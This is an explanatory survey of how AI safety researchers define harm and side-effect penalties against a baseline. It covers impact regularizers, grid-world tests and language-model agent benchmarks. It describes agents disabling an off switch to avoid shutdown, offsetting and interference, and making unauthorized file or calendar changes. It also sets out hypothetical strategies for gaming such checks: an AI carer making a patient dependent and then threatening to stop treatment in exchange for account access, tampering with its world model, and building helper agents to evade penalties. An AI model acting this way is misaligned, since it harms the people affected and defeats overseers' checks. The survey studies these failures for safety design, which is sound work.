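Comparisons of average harm cannot form a circle, because each treatment has a single average. The three averages were equal when outcomes were scored by rank, but rank is only one possible scale. Sawant and Stensrud try two others. On both scales, death scores 0 and a cure scores 9 or 10, depending on side effects. The first scale puts the three kinds of continuing infection close together, at 3, 4 and 5. The second spreads them out, with 1 for extensively resistant disease, 5 for disease that resists weak antibiotics, and 8 for latent infection.

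| Treatment | Ranks 1 to 6 | Infections close together | Infections spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| Strong antibiotics | 3.5 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Weak antibiotics | 3.5 | 5.0 | 5.8 |

The second scale reverses the first scale's order of the treatments. Sawant and Stensrud note that a scale can be chosen to put the three treatments in any order while still ranking the outcomes from worst to best. Using average harm therefore replaces a dispute about unobservable outcomes with one about how bad each outcome is. People can at least discuss that openly, and a definition of individual harm that weighs losses by their size needs such a scale too.

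Sawant and Stensrud also consider a hospital that counts each harmed patient as heavily as *w* patients who benefit. If *w* is greater than 2, the hospital refuses to switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics, so the circle never starts. If *w* is greater than 5, it refuses every switch, because no option helps more than five sixths of patients compared with another. The default then determines which of the three treatments the hospital uses, even if that default is weak antibiotics.

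### Coherent preferences, missing evidence

Critics of individual harm often say that it leads to incoherent choices. The usual standard of coherence is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's four axioms, one of which rules out circular preferences. In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) prove that people can care about what would have happened and still satisfy all four axioms, as long as their preferences concern complete situations, including the outcomes of the options they did not take.

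On this view, choosing strong antibiotics over no treatment is a different situation from choosing them over weak antibiotics, and the tuberculosis circle wrongly treats the two as one. A hospital with three options should compare them all at once and give each a single number, which rules out a circle. For instance, it could score each treatment by how many of the other two it beats, averaged over patients. If a patient's three possible outcomes are independent, no treatment scores 1.11, strong antibiotics 1.00 and weak antibiotics 0.89.

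Koch and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of this solution. The ranking of two options can depend on a third. In one of their examples, option *a* ranks above option *b* when a third option succeeds a quarter of the time, but below it when the third option succeeds three quarters of the time. Anyone who specifies harm this way therefore has to justify the list of options as well as the utilities. The same difficulty arose when adding the option of alerting the driver changed the verdict on the self-driving car.

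Koch and colleagues also answer an objection from Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil that uses Russian roulette as an example. One gun kills with a probability of 1/6 and the other with a probability of 1/7. Suppose a rule gives the safer gun half as much credit per life saved as the other gun. If the two outcomes are independent, 1/7 of all players would survive only with the safer gun, and 5/42 would survive only with the other. Half of 1/7 is less than 5/42, so the rule absurdly favors the more dangerous gun.

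Koch and colleagues apply the same numbers to cash bail. Without bail, 83 per cent of defendants avoid rearrest before trial, and with cash bail 86 per cent do. If the outcomes are independent, bail prevents the rearrest of about 14 per cent and causes the rearrest of about 12 per cent. A judge could reasonably give more weight to the people whose rearrest the state's own action causes, and release everyone without bail. The reply shows that such a preference need not be foolish. But the figure of 12 per cent comes from assuming independence, and the court's records could not confirm it.

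Koch and Imai had earlier proved that experiments determine the expected value of a utility function in every population only if the function is additive, meaning that it is a sum of terms that each depend on the outcome of one option. Harm is not additive, because it depends on the product of two outcomes. If 1 is survival and 0 is death, a treatment harms a patient when y₀(1 − y₁) equals 1, where y₀ is the outcome without the treatment and y₁ is the outcome with it. An additive function must give treatments 1 and 2 the same value, because their survival rates are the same. Any measure that prefers treatment 1 for harming fewer people therefore relies on something beyond the survival rates.

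Koch and colleagues think statisticians should leave the choice of utility function to the people making the decision. That answers the charge of incoherence better than it answers the objection they quote from Sarvet and Stensrud, that policies based on counterfactuals impose "an unverifiable metaphysics". A regulator may be entitled to care about individual harm and still be unable to tell whether a system has caused any.

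Researchers who train AI systems to avoid individual harm must fill this gap with an assumption. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* subtracts a penalty for the harm rate from the system's reward. In its introductory example, four patients receive surgery or medication at two points in time. Surgery both times gives the best total outcome, 30, but leaves patients worse off than medication would have in half the cases. Surgery followed by medication lowers the total to 29 and the harm rate to a quarter.

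In this invented example, the researchers can see both outcomes for every patient. For real data, they assume a correlation ρ between a patient's outcomes under the two actions. If the outcomes follow bell curves with means r and r′ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the harm rate of the first action is

Φ((r′ − r)/σ), where σ² = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂,

and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Suppose the new treatment raises the average score from 50 to 60 and both standard deviations are 10. The harm rate is then 24 per cent if ρ is 0, 16 per cent if it is 0.5, and about 1 per cent if it is 0.9. The data cannot reveal ρ, so *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends repeating the analysis with a range of plausible values. Under a limit of 5 per cent, the treatment would pass with a correlation of 0.9 and fail with one of 0.5.

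## What did research on side effects find about choosing a baseline?

Researchers who study the side effects of AI systems have mostly worked in small simulated worlds whose rules they wrote themselves. Unlike a doctor, who can't both treat and not treat the same patient, they can rerun a simulation to see what would have happened if the system had acted differently. They can therefore test a baseline without any doubt about the counterfactuals.

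The systems learn by reinforcement: they try out actions, receive numerical rewards and learn to choose the actions that earn the most. Designers usually write a reward for the task and leave out almost everything else. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that has to get from one point to another as quickly as possible, with a vase in its path. The reward doesn't account for the vase, so the agent breaks it. A strict rule against irreversible changes would save the vase, but it would also stop an agent from making an omelette, because breaking an egg can't be undone.

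Krakovna and colleagues instead subtract an impact penalty from the reward. At each step the agent receives

r − β × d(s; s′),

where r is the task reward, s is the state that the agent's action led to, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far apart the two states are, and β is a weight. Suppose that breaking something costs 5 points after weighting. The agent then walks around the vase, because the short cut is worth only 1 point, but it still breaks the eggs for an omelette worth 50.

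Designers can choose the baseline s′ and the measure d separately. The baseline also serves a different purpose here than in most definitions of harm. Marklund and colleagues point out that researchers on side effects use it to measure how much an agent changes its environment, not how well it performs. Under some measures, the agent receives as large a penalty for an improvement as for damage.

### Sushi on a conveyor belt

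The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated sushi restaurant on a small grid. A conveyor belt carries a sushi dish towards a hungry person, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it needs the same number of steps whether it leaves the sushi alone or pushes it off the belt on the way.

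Once the person has eaten the sushi, the world cannot return to its starting state. An agent that loses points for this has a reason to push the dish off the belt, and the trained agents did so with two of the three measures of deviation. This is interference, where the agent tries to stay close to the baseline by preventing changes that people or nature would have made.

The temporal account of harm has the same flaw, since it wrongly counts a patient's decline from disease as harm done by the doctor. In a penalty, the flaw also changes how the system behaves. An AI carer trained with such a penalty might try to keep its patients from ever leaving the ward.

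### The vase goes back

An inaction baseline avoids interference. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, compares the world with one in which the AI is never turned on. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an activation signal that very occasionally fails to arrive, so the AI staying off has a nonzero probability. Krakovna and colleagues use a version that is easier to simulate, in which the agent takes a "no-op" action at every step. This has the same effect as switching it off for that step. The person still eats the sushi in this baseline, so the agent gains nothing by stopping them.

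In the next test, a vase on the belt will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt and should then stay put for the rest of the 20 steps. But the vase breaks in the inaction baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent loses points for it at every step. Under most versions of the penalty, the agent learned to lift the vase off, collect the reward and put the vase back. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

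The hospital patient would decline to 40 without care. Under such a penalty, a carer that had earned its reward by bringing her to 80 would keep losing points for the 40-point difference unless it let her decline. The harm formula of Richens and colleagues doesn't create this incentive, because it counts only outcomes worse than the default.

### Doing nothing for one step

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), by Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli, introduced the stepwise inaction baseline. This is the state that would have followed if the agent had taken all its earlier actions but done nothing in place of its latest one. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it off. The agent is therefore penalized for lifting the vase only once, in the same step in which it earns the reward, and has no reason to put it back.

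This baseline misses delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt. Immediately afterwards the vase is intact, as it would have been if the agent had done nothing. By the time the vase breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at its latest step, so the agent never receives a penalty for breaking it.

The remedy is to simulate the future twice, once from the actual state and once from the baseline state, with an idle agent in both. The vase breaks only in the first simulation, so the agent is penalized when it puts the vase on the belt. Turner and colleagues compare the two simulations at a single later moment, which misses anything that happens after that moment. Krakovna and colleagues, who adopted this baseline in a later version of their paper, average the comparison over all future steps and give later steps less weight.

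These simulations need a model that predicts the world well, and Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect one. Simulating an idle agent can also distort the penalty. If a robot jumps, the simulation freezes its controls in mid-air, so the penalty includes a crash landing that the robot would have avoided. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, therefore want simulations in which the agent can carry on with its plan. And when doing nothing would be disastrous, as it would for a car on a winding road, the crash in the baseline can hide the damage that the agent does.

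### How far from the baseline?

An obvious measure of deviation is how hard it is to reach the baseline state s′ from the actual state s. The reachability of state y from state x, written R(x; y), is 1 if the agent is already at y, 0 if it can never get there, and γᴺ if the best route takes N steps, where γ is a discount factor of at most 1. In a world with chance events, R is the expected value of γᴺ. The unreachability of the baseline is 1 − R(s; s′).

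This measure takes its maximum value of 1 after any irreversible change, however small. An agent that has broken one vase has nothing more to lose by breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed relative reachability, the average loss of access to all the states in the world:

(1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

The sum runs over every state x, and |S| is the number of states.

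Suppose a room contains ten vases and nothing else in it can change. Each vase is either intact or broken, which makes 1,024 possible states. With γ = 1, the relative reachability penalty for breaking one vase is 0.5, because half of these states can no longer be reached. Breaking a second raises the penalty to 0.75. The unreachability penalty would be 1 in both cases. But breaking the tenth vase adds less than a thousandth to the relative reachability penalty, so this measure distinguishes small damage from large only up to a point. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that people could give more weight to the states they value.

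Turner and colleagues replaced states with goals. Their measure, attainable utility, uses a set of n auxiliary reward functions that have nothing to do with the task:

(1/n) × Σ |Vᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)|,

where Vᵢ(s) is the most that the agent could earn from state s onwards if the i-th function were its real reward. Because this takes the absolute difference, gaining abilities costs as much as losing them. According to Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the method produced cautious but effective behaviour even with randomly generated functions. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, got good results with a single random function in large worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, where patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules.

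Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of baseline and measure in the sushi world, the vase world, and a third world where a box blocks the agent's way. The agent can push the box into a corner, where it can't be moved again, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the side, where it can still be moved. Either way, the agent ends up on the far side of the box and can't restore the original arrangement.

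| Measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Fails box | Fails box, and also vase if γ < 1 | Fails box |
| Relative reachability | Fails sushi | Fails vase, except when only irreversible losses count | Passes all three |
| Attainable utility | Fails sushi | Fails vase in most runs | Passes all three |

The researchers tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 for each penalty and kept the best, so the failures don't come from one badly chosen weight. With the starting state as baseline, unreachability passes the sushi test only because the agent can't get back to that state whatever it does, so the penalty is constant and doesn't affect its behaviour. The exception in the second row works because the agent can always put the vase back. Lifting it off therefore incurs no penalty, which leaves the agent nothing to offset, but this version doesn't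 penalise any other reversible change either.

A fourth world had an off switch that ended the run before the agent could reach its goal, unless the agent disabled the switch. With the inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch if the penalty counted only lost options. They left it alone if the penalty also counted gained options, presumably because an agent gains options by avoiding shutdown. But counting gains also discourages improvements that people would want. Krakovna and colleagues could not test their stepwise method in this world.

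### The open door

Krakovna and several of the same co-authors later recommended against stepwise inaction, although it looks like the right choice in the table. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to leave a house to go to the store. The agent opens the front door, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside.

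With stepwise inaction and simulated futures, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, because the vase would break if the agent then did nothing and left the door open. Closing the door afterwards doesn't reduce the penalty, because one step later the baseline already includes the broken vase. If the baseline is inaction from the start, the agent is still at home and the vase is intact, so closing the door brings the world closer to the baseline and reduces the penalty.

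Closing the door is also offsetting, but people want this kind. Opening the door was only a means of getting to the store, whereas saving the vase from the belt was the purpose of the task. A stepwise inaction baseline removes the incentive for both kinds of offsetting, and a baseline of inaction from the start creates an incentive for both.

The 2020 proposal starts from the idea that side effects matter because people may want to do something else in the same place later. The agent gets a bonus for being able to complete a randomly chosen future task, starting from wherever the current one leaves off. A broken vase can't hold flowers, so breaking it reduces the bonus. On its own, the bonus would bring back interference, because eaten sushi rules out every future task that involves the sushi. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add an imaginary reference agent that did nothing during the current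 task. For each future task, the bonus is proportional to

γ^max(n, n′),

where n is the number of steps that the real agent would need and n′ the number that the reference agent would need.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the reference agent needs 5 steps. The real agent gets a bonus of 0.59 if it needs 5 steps or fewer, but only 0.43 if it needs 8. If the person has eaten the sushi in the reference agent's world, n′ is infinite, so the bonus for a sushi task is zero whatever the real agent does.

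Formally, a bonus creates an incentive to interfere if, without the task reward, some policy earns a larger bonus than the baseline policy does. Krakovna and colleagues prove that their bonus creates no such incentive in a world without chance events, because max(n, n′) is never smaller than n′, so no policy can earn more than doing nothing.

Agents using the full method avoided both side effects and interference in every experiment where exact calculation was feasible. A bonus for reversibility alone prevented side effects only in the vase world, because the other tasks required some irreversible action. When a neural network estimated the bonus, the agent using the full method interfered with the sushi 0.05 times per run on average, compared with 0.64 times without the reference agent. It still caused about one side effect per run in the hardest puzzle, where an agent without any bonus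 caused three.

Chance events complicate the definition. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a person who walks into a room one time in ten and knocks over a vase. The agent should not interfere when this happens, and it should not break the vase itself the other nine times. The baseline must therefore have the same random events as the actual world, just as it needed the same weather in the hospital example. They write that it is unclear how to arrange this outside a simulation.

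### Why offsetting remained unsolved

The future-task method compares the world with how it would be if the agent had done nothing from the start, so it also gives the agent a reason to put the rescued vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues suggest solving this through the task reward. If the agent earns a point for every moment that the vase is intact, it loses more reward than it gains by putting the vase back.

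Lindner and colleagues doubt that this works in general. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore the side effects of the states it is rewarded for maintaining. Many tasks have no end point and give reward gradually. An agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing its task also has a reason to resist being switched off. They conclude that offsetting "is still an unsolved problem" and that researchers need a new baseline.

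Lindner and colleagues suggest using causal models. If a task has a definite goal state, a causal graph shows which later states result from reaching it. The agent would have to leave those alone but could undo its other effects. The vase survives because the agent took it off the belt, so the agent may not put it back, but it may close the door because the open door is not a result of reaching the store. This approach needs a correct causal graph and a definite goal, and Lindner and colleagues leave open how to handle tasks without such a goal.

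Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, add that the harm of offsetting depends partly on time. Undoing a change after a minute usually does little damage, but after several years people may have made decisions that rely on the change. They consider a compromise in which the agent plans a limited number of steps at once and compares the whole plan with doing nothing over the same period. The agent could close the door within that period and would have no reason to reverse what it did years ago. Effects that appear after the period ends would again escape the penalty. The designer would also have to choose the length of the period.

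### When every action changes the weather

In a chaotic environment, small disturbances grow until they affect almost everything. A robot crossing a street may change every detail of the weather months later. Lindner and colleagues point out that every action then leads far from the baseline, whichever version of inaction is used. A large β makes the agent do nothing, but if β is small enough to let it act, the penalty may not distinguish a serious side effect, such as a hurricane, from a harmless change in the wind.

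The problem is less serious if only unusual actions have such effects, because a robot can work without firing a weapon but not without moving. It gets worse as agents get better at prediction, since they foresee more differences. Designers often start with a large β and reduce it until the agent does something useful. According to Lindner and colleagues, the useful range can be so narrow that one reduction takes the agent straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour.

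One response is to describe the world more coarsely. Naiff and Goel discuss a proposal to track billions of features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange, and ignore the positions of atoms. But the features can be badly chosen. They repeat an example in which an AI system calculates that its actions will slightly shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Killing every human would be trivial in comparison if impact were measured by the mass displaced.

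Another response, which Lindner and colleagues take from Armstrong and Levinstein, is to compare probabilities instead of single courses of events. The weather on a given day next year is about equally uncertain whether or not the robot crosses the street, so the two probability distributions are nearly the same. This would remove much of the spurious impact, but it causes a problem in the example of the person who knocks over a vase one time in ten. An agent could stop the person every time and then break the vase itself one time in ten, without changing the probability of a broken vase. Average harm has the same weakness, since one person's gain can cancel out another's loss.

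A penalty on change also needs to specify which changes are bad. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases, compared with an idle plant. The system might choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen. No choice of baseline would correct this, because the penalty measures the mass of the waste and ignores its toxicity.

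### From grid squares to email

Some researchers still use these baselines. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses stepwise inaction because it penalizes the effects of each action only once and does not penalize an agent for doing nothing. But much of the practical concern is now about language-model agents, which send emails, edit files and change calendars. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly tested such agents for risky actions or added safeguards, and have done less to train them to avoid side effects.

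The older methods do not transfer easily to language-model agents. On a grid, an agent has a handful of possible moves, and one of them is to stay put. A language-model agent's actions are implicit in the text it produces. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, explain that this makes it hard to define the set of possible actions, and so to say what a different action would have been. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which puts a price on agents' side effects, has the parties fix the no-op action by contract, so the operator can't pick a convenient baseline after seeing the price.

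*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility to these agents. Several overseers, which may be smaller language models, score each proposed action and a cautious baseline action, such as deferring to someone else. The penalty is the total difference between the scores. The program raises the penalty's weight, β, after a bad outcome and lowers it after a good one, so nobody has to guess it in advance. With enough weight, the agent always takes the baseline action, so the method can keep bad outcomes rare only if the baseline action seldom leads to one.

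*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) replaces the counterfactual baseline with a list of permissions. For each of 201 office tasks, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorized. Any other change the agent made counts as damage, apart from a few bookkeeping exceptions. For example, someone who asks an agent to cancel one meeting has not authorized it to cancel the whole series. Across 11 models, 15.2 per cent of all runs included an unauthorized change, as did 12.8 per cent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate was 38.8 per cent when the request was ambiguous, for example when two emails fitted the user's description and the agent forwarded one without asking.

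This check looks only at the agent's own changes, so it needs no simulated futures and an agent gains nothing by interfering with other people's changes. But it measures disobedience rather than harm, and people don't always agree about what a request permits. In a blinded review, three annotators judged a set of changes. They reached a clear majority on 78 and agreed with the benchmark on 72 of those, but reached no clear majority on some others. Instructing agents to ask for confirmation cut unauthorized changes by 52 to 71 per cent in three models, but lowered task success by 13 to 17 percentage points.

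### Favours at an absent team's expense

Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, tested a penalty for harm on language-model agents. Two agents share a code repository, each with its own task and files. One agent, the requester, needs a change to a file that the other owns. Such changes should go through a reviewer, but the reviewer stops responding after two warm-up tasks. The owner can then make the change, though nobody has told it to help and it gets no reward for helping.

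Other teams, absent from the conversation, also depend on some of these files. In what Choudhury and colleagues call trap tasks, the obvious change breaks an absent team's service, but a more careful change would satisfy the requester without harming anyone. For example, the obvious change might be to raise a shared page limit from 100 to 1,000 for every service, and the careful one to create a separate limit for the requester. In the main experiment, with four models, agents did at least one favour in 58.8 per cent of runs, and 43.7 per cent of favours on trap tasks harmed an absent team. That share was at most 1.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and up to 75.2 per cent for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

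Choudhury and colleagues tested the penalty with GPT-6-Luna in 20 runs of ten trap tasks each. Agents normally earn 10 points for every test that their own work passes. Under the penalty, both agents also lost 10 points for every failed test belonging to an absent team, and they saw a record of their losses before each task. Two other groups had no penalty but received a report on the failures that the previous task had caused. The more detailed version of the report identified the exact change responsible.

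| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Favours that did harm | Requester's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 77.5% | 43.9% | 77.5% |
| Harm penalty | 70.5% | 24.1% | 70.5% |
| Report on failures | 82.5% | 25.5% | 83.0% |
| Report naming the cause | 87.0% | 20.7% | 83.5% |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours, from about 68 to 34 out of 200 tasks. Harmless favours rose from about 87 to 107, because owners often found a safer way to help. Total favours still fell by 14, and the requester's success fell by the same amount. In at least one case, the penalty stopped a safe favour. Without the penalty, the owner had made a change that affected only the requester's service. With it, the owner only endorsed the proposal, and the requester kept asking a reviewer who never answered. The overall drop in favours is small enough, over 20 runs, that it could be partly chance. Still,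 the detailed report left roughly 36 harmful favours, about as few as the penalty did, without any loss of help.

To decide whether a favour did harm, Choudhury and colleagues reversed only the change made as a favour, kept everything else the same and ran the absent team's tests again. If the tests now passed, the favour had caused the failure. Anyone can carry out this but-for test in software because a repository, unlike a patient, can be returned to an earlier state.

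The penalty uses a cruder comparison, counting every failed test at the end of a task. That is adequate here because each task begins with a fresh copy of the repository in which all the tests pass, and the absent teams never change anything. The starting state and the result of inaction are therefore the same, so the experiment can't show which is the better baseline. In a working company, other people would also change the code and sometimes break it. An agent that lost points for every failed test would have a reason to block their changes, much as the agent in the restaurant had a reason to push the sushi off the belt.

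## Can a system manipulate the baseline it is judged against?

A comparative specification requires people to end up no worse off than a baseline. A system can comply by treating people well or by lowering the baseline. It can't change a baseline such as a patient's earlier state, which is on record. But if the baseline is what would happen if the system stopped work today, it may be able to change that, because the outcome depends on what it did yesterday.

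### A patient who can't do without the carer

Suppose a new patient would score 80 under the care of the hospital's nurses. An AI carer takes over and puts her on a drug that works less well than ordinary nursing and is dangerous to stop. After a month, she would drop to 20 if the carer did nothing more, even if nurses looked after her. The carer continues the doses, and she stays at 50. She is 30 points better off than if the carer had done nothing at the latest step, but 30 points worse off than if the hospital had never installed it. If the drug were so addictive that stopping it would leave her at 0, the comparison with inaction would show a benefit of 50 points, although she would still score 50.

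A stepwise inaction baseline is harder to manipulate if it includes simulated futures. Let I(t) be the score the patient would eventually have if the carer did nothing after day t. The test on day t compares I(t), which includes that day's action, with I(t − 1), which does not. Before the first dose, I is 80. If no action may lower I, it can never fall to 20, so the test rejects any dose that would make the patient dependent. The manipulation works only against a weaker test.

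For example, the simulation may be too short. If withdrawal symptoms take ten days to appear and the simulation covers a week, I(t) seems to stay at 80. Giving less weight to later days has a similar effect. With a discount factor of 0.9 per day, a loss of 60 points thirty days from now counts as only 2.5 points.

Engineers may also tolerate small losses, because no model is exact. If each action is allowed to lower the patient's I(t) by one point, sixty actions can take it from 80 to 20 without failing any test.

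The hospital might also accept the step that creates the dependence. If the test only imposes a penalty, the carer incurs it once and may gain more than that in later rewards. Or the hospital might start testing too late, for instance when it certifies a software update using the patients' condition that day. I(t) is then already 20, so continuing the drug passes the test.

Definitions based on causal models have the same gap. Beckers and colleagues let the default utility depend on the context, meaning the values of the background variables. These values are set outside the model, so the carer can't change the default within it. But whoever builds the model decides when it begins. Suppose the default utility is 80. If the model begins before the first dose, the carer could have left the patient to the nurses, and the measure in *Quantifying Harm* gives a harm of 30. If the model begins a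 month later, the carer can only continue, for a utility of 50, or stop, for a utility of 20. Continuing is the better option, so the measure gives a harm of 0.

A capable system might also tamper with the world model used to calculate its impact. Naiff and Goel point out that a system which judges its impact by its own world model has an incentive to change the model until the impact looks low. They think this incentive is stronger than the one to tamper with a reward signal, because changing the model also helps the system achieve goals in the real world. The baseline is probably the easiest part of the model to falsify, since nobody observes it. In guaranteed safe AI, the world model is separate from the system, but people would still have to keep it out of the system's reach.

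### Threats and commitments

A carer can also lower the baseline by committing to do something worse. Suppose it arranges to stop treating the dependent patient unless the ward gives it access to the hospital's accounts. Her score is still 50, but it would now fall to 20 if the ward refused.

Philosophers have argued about such cases since Robert Nozick's 1969 article on coercion. In both threats and offers, someone will bring about a consequence if and only if another person does a certain thing. Nozick distinguishes them by a baseline, the "normal or natural or expected course of events". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* explains that the test is to compare the result the recipient likes less with this baseline. A robber's victim who keeps her money gets hurt, which is worse than normal, so the robber is making a threat. A customer who doesn't pay for a holiday gets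 no holiday, which is normal, so the salesman is making an offer.

By this test, the carer is making a threat if it normally treats patients without conditions. But if it has often broken off treatment for no reason, the staff may expect it to do so again, and a promise to continue in return for access looks like an offer. In Nozick's example, a slave owner beats an enslaved man every morning, whatever the man does, and one day proposes to skip the next beating if the man does something for him. In the encyclopedia entry *Coercion*, Kiener calls this an offer compared with a statistical baseline (what normally happens) and a threat compared with a moral baseline (what morality requires). An abuser therefore benefits from past abuse under a statistical baseline, because every unprovoked beating makes the next one more normal.

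Nozick's solution is to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The philosopher Michael Gorr objected that if preferences matter when the two baselines differ, they should also matter when the baselines agree. In that case, an electricity company that cuts off customers who don't pay would be coercing them, since they would prefer free electricity. Alan Wertheimer, the leading defender of a moral baseline, holds that a proposal is a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than he or she ought to be, often by violating the recipient's rights. Beating a man every day does not lower this baseline, because it does not reduce what he is owed. A threat coerces only if the recipient also has no reasonable choice but to give in.

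David Zimmerman proposed a baseline that excludes interference by whoever makes the offer. In his example, an employer offers a starving person on an island a job that pays just enough to live on. The offer is coercive if the employer traps the person there by preventing anyone from building boats. Similarly, the carer's offer to keep its patient at 50 is coercive, because she would be at 80 if the carer hadn't caused her addiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the coercion may lie in preventing the boats rather than in offering the job. This fits the test with simulated futures, which rejects the doses that create the dependence but accepts the care that follows.

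Joan McGregor explains coercion through bargaining power instead of a baseline. In her account, one party coerces another when it can influence whether some serious evil happens to them and takes advantage of that dependence. A specification could limit dependence, for example by requiring that the patient's score stay at 70 or above if the carer stopped. The carer would then have little to threaten her with. But the rule would also forbid an AI system from running a life-support machine that no human could run equally well.

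### Building a second agent

In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), Stuart Armstrong describes how an agent could evade a stepwise penalty by building another agent. In his grid world, a robot earns a reward when any robot reaches a blue button. The penalty is attainable utility with one auxiliary goal, reaching a red button, so it depends only on the robot's own ability to reach that button.

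The robot, here called the builder, finds nearby parts for a helper. It assembles the helper and programs it to do nothing for two turns, then whatever the builder wants. The delay keeps the helper out of the builder's way, so the builder could still reach the red button as quickly as before, and creating the helper incurs no penalty. From then on the builder does nothing, which matches the baseline, so the penalty is zero whatever the helper does.

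Simulating futures doesn't always prevent a system from manipulating its baseline. The helper can follow a program that preserves the builder's access to the red button as long as the builder behaves as it does in the simulation, and that allows anything once the builder behaves differently. The helper then behaves well in the simulation but badly in reality. But if the simulated builder does nothing, the helper can't distinguish simulation from reality and is never completely free of constraints.

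Using inaction from the start as the baseline closes only part of the loophole. Armstrong considers a penalty for becoming more able to reach the red button than an idle robot would be. The builder starts eight steps from the red button and loses points if it comes closer, so it has to take a 28-turn detour to the blue button. A helper can go straight there in nine turns, so building one saves time if it takes fewer than 19 turns. The helper passes within one step of the red button, but the penalty counts only the builder's abilities. The builder must give up control of the helper, because being able to order it to press the red button would count as one of the builder's own abilities. The helper would still cause a penalty by pressing the red button, but not by being able to press it.

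A penalty for losing abilities is harder to evade in this way. If the builder has to give up its own legs to make a helper, it can no longer reach the red button and is penalized for that. An obvious fix for the other kind of penalty is to count the helper's abilities too, but a helper is hard to define. Armstrong notes that a helper could be as simple as a boulder set rolling in the right direction, and it makes little sense to ask what would happen if a boulder decided to turn.

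The builder doesn't need a helper. Armstrong points out that it could disable its own ability to turn and then walk straight past the red button. It could no longer press the button, so approaching the button would incur no penalty. Like the carer's threat, this is a commitment, but its purpose is to make the builder look less powerful.

Naiff and Goel add that a system could persuade a human to act on its behalf. They also explain that a penalty is immune to the problem if it tracks features of the world, such as air pressure or share prices, because it then doesn't matter who changed them. The patient's score is such a feature. Suppose the AI carer starts a second program that will get her addicted. A long enough simulation in which the carer then does nothing still includes that program and shows her score falling. A single-step simulation would probably miss the fall, and later tests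 would find only that the carer was idle.

### Ten points from one patient, ten for another

If a specification concerns total welfare, a system can offset harm to one person by helping another. Suppose an action lowers one patient's welfare score from 80 to 70 and raises another's from 60 to 70. The total stays at 140, so the action meets a requirement that total welfare not fall below the baseline, but it violates a requirement that no patient fall below their own baseline.

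Beckers and colleagues calculate each person's harm separately and never let it go below zero, so the total harm here is 10, whatever the other patient gains. But a total doesn't show who is harmed. They imagine two policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. People would feel very differently about these policies if one harmed people at random and the other harmed only members of a poor minority. Similarly, the expected harm is the same whether a policy is certain to harm one particular person or gives each of *n* people a 1/*n* chance of being the victim.

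Beckers and colleagues discuss a proposal by Heidari and colleagues to replace the sum of the probabilities, p₁ + … + pₙ, with w(p₁) + … + w(pₙ), where the function *w* gives some probabilities more weight than others. Suppose one policy is certain to harm one of ten patients, and another gives each of them a 10 per cent chance of harm. If *w* treats small probabilities as zero, the shared risk counts as no harm. If *w* turns 10 per cent into 20 per cent, the shared risk counts as twice the certain harm. According to Beckers and colleagues, people judge some cases the first way and others the second.

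*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* defines both a harm rate and a harm value, which is the expected size of the losses. A limit on only one of these leaves room for manipulation, because a system can concentrate a large loss on one patient if the limit is on the number harmed, or harm many patients slightly if it is on the total loss.

Naiff and Goel suggest a stricter rule for measuring impact, which counts an act as high-impact if it is high-impact for any human. If this rule were applied to harm, no gain to one patient could justify a loss to another. The AI carer could then never move a nurse from a patient who would lose one point to a patient who would gain forty, but hospitals have to make such choices every day. Applying the rule to each person also requires counterfactuals about individuals, which trials usually can't supply.

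### Fixing the baseline in advance

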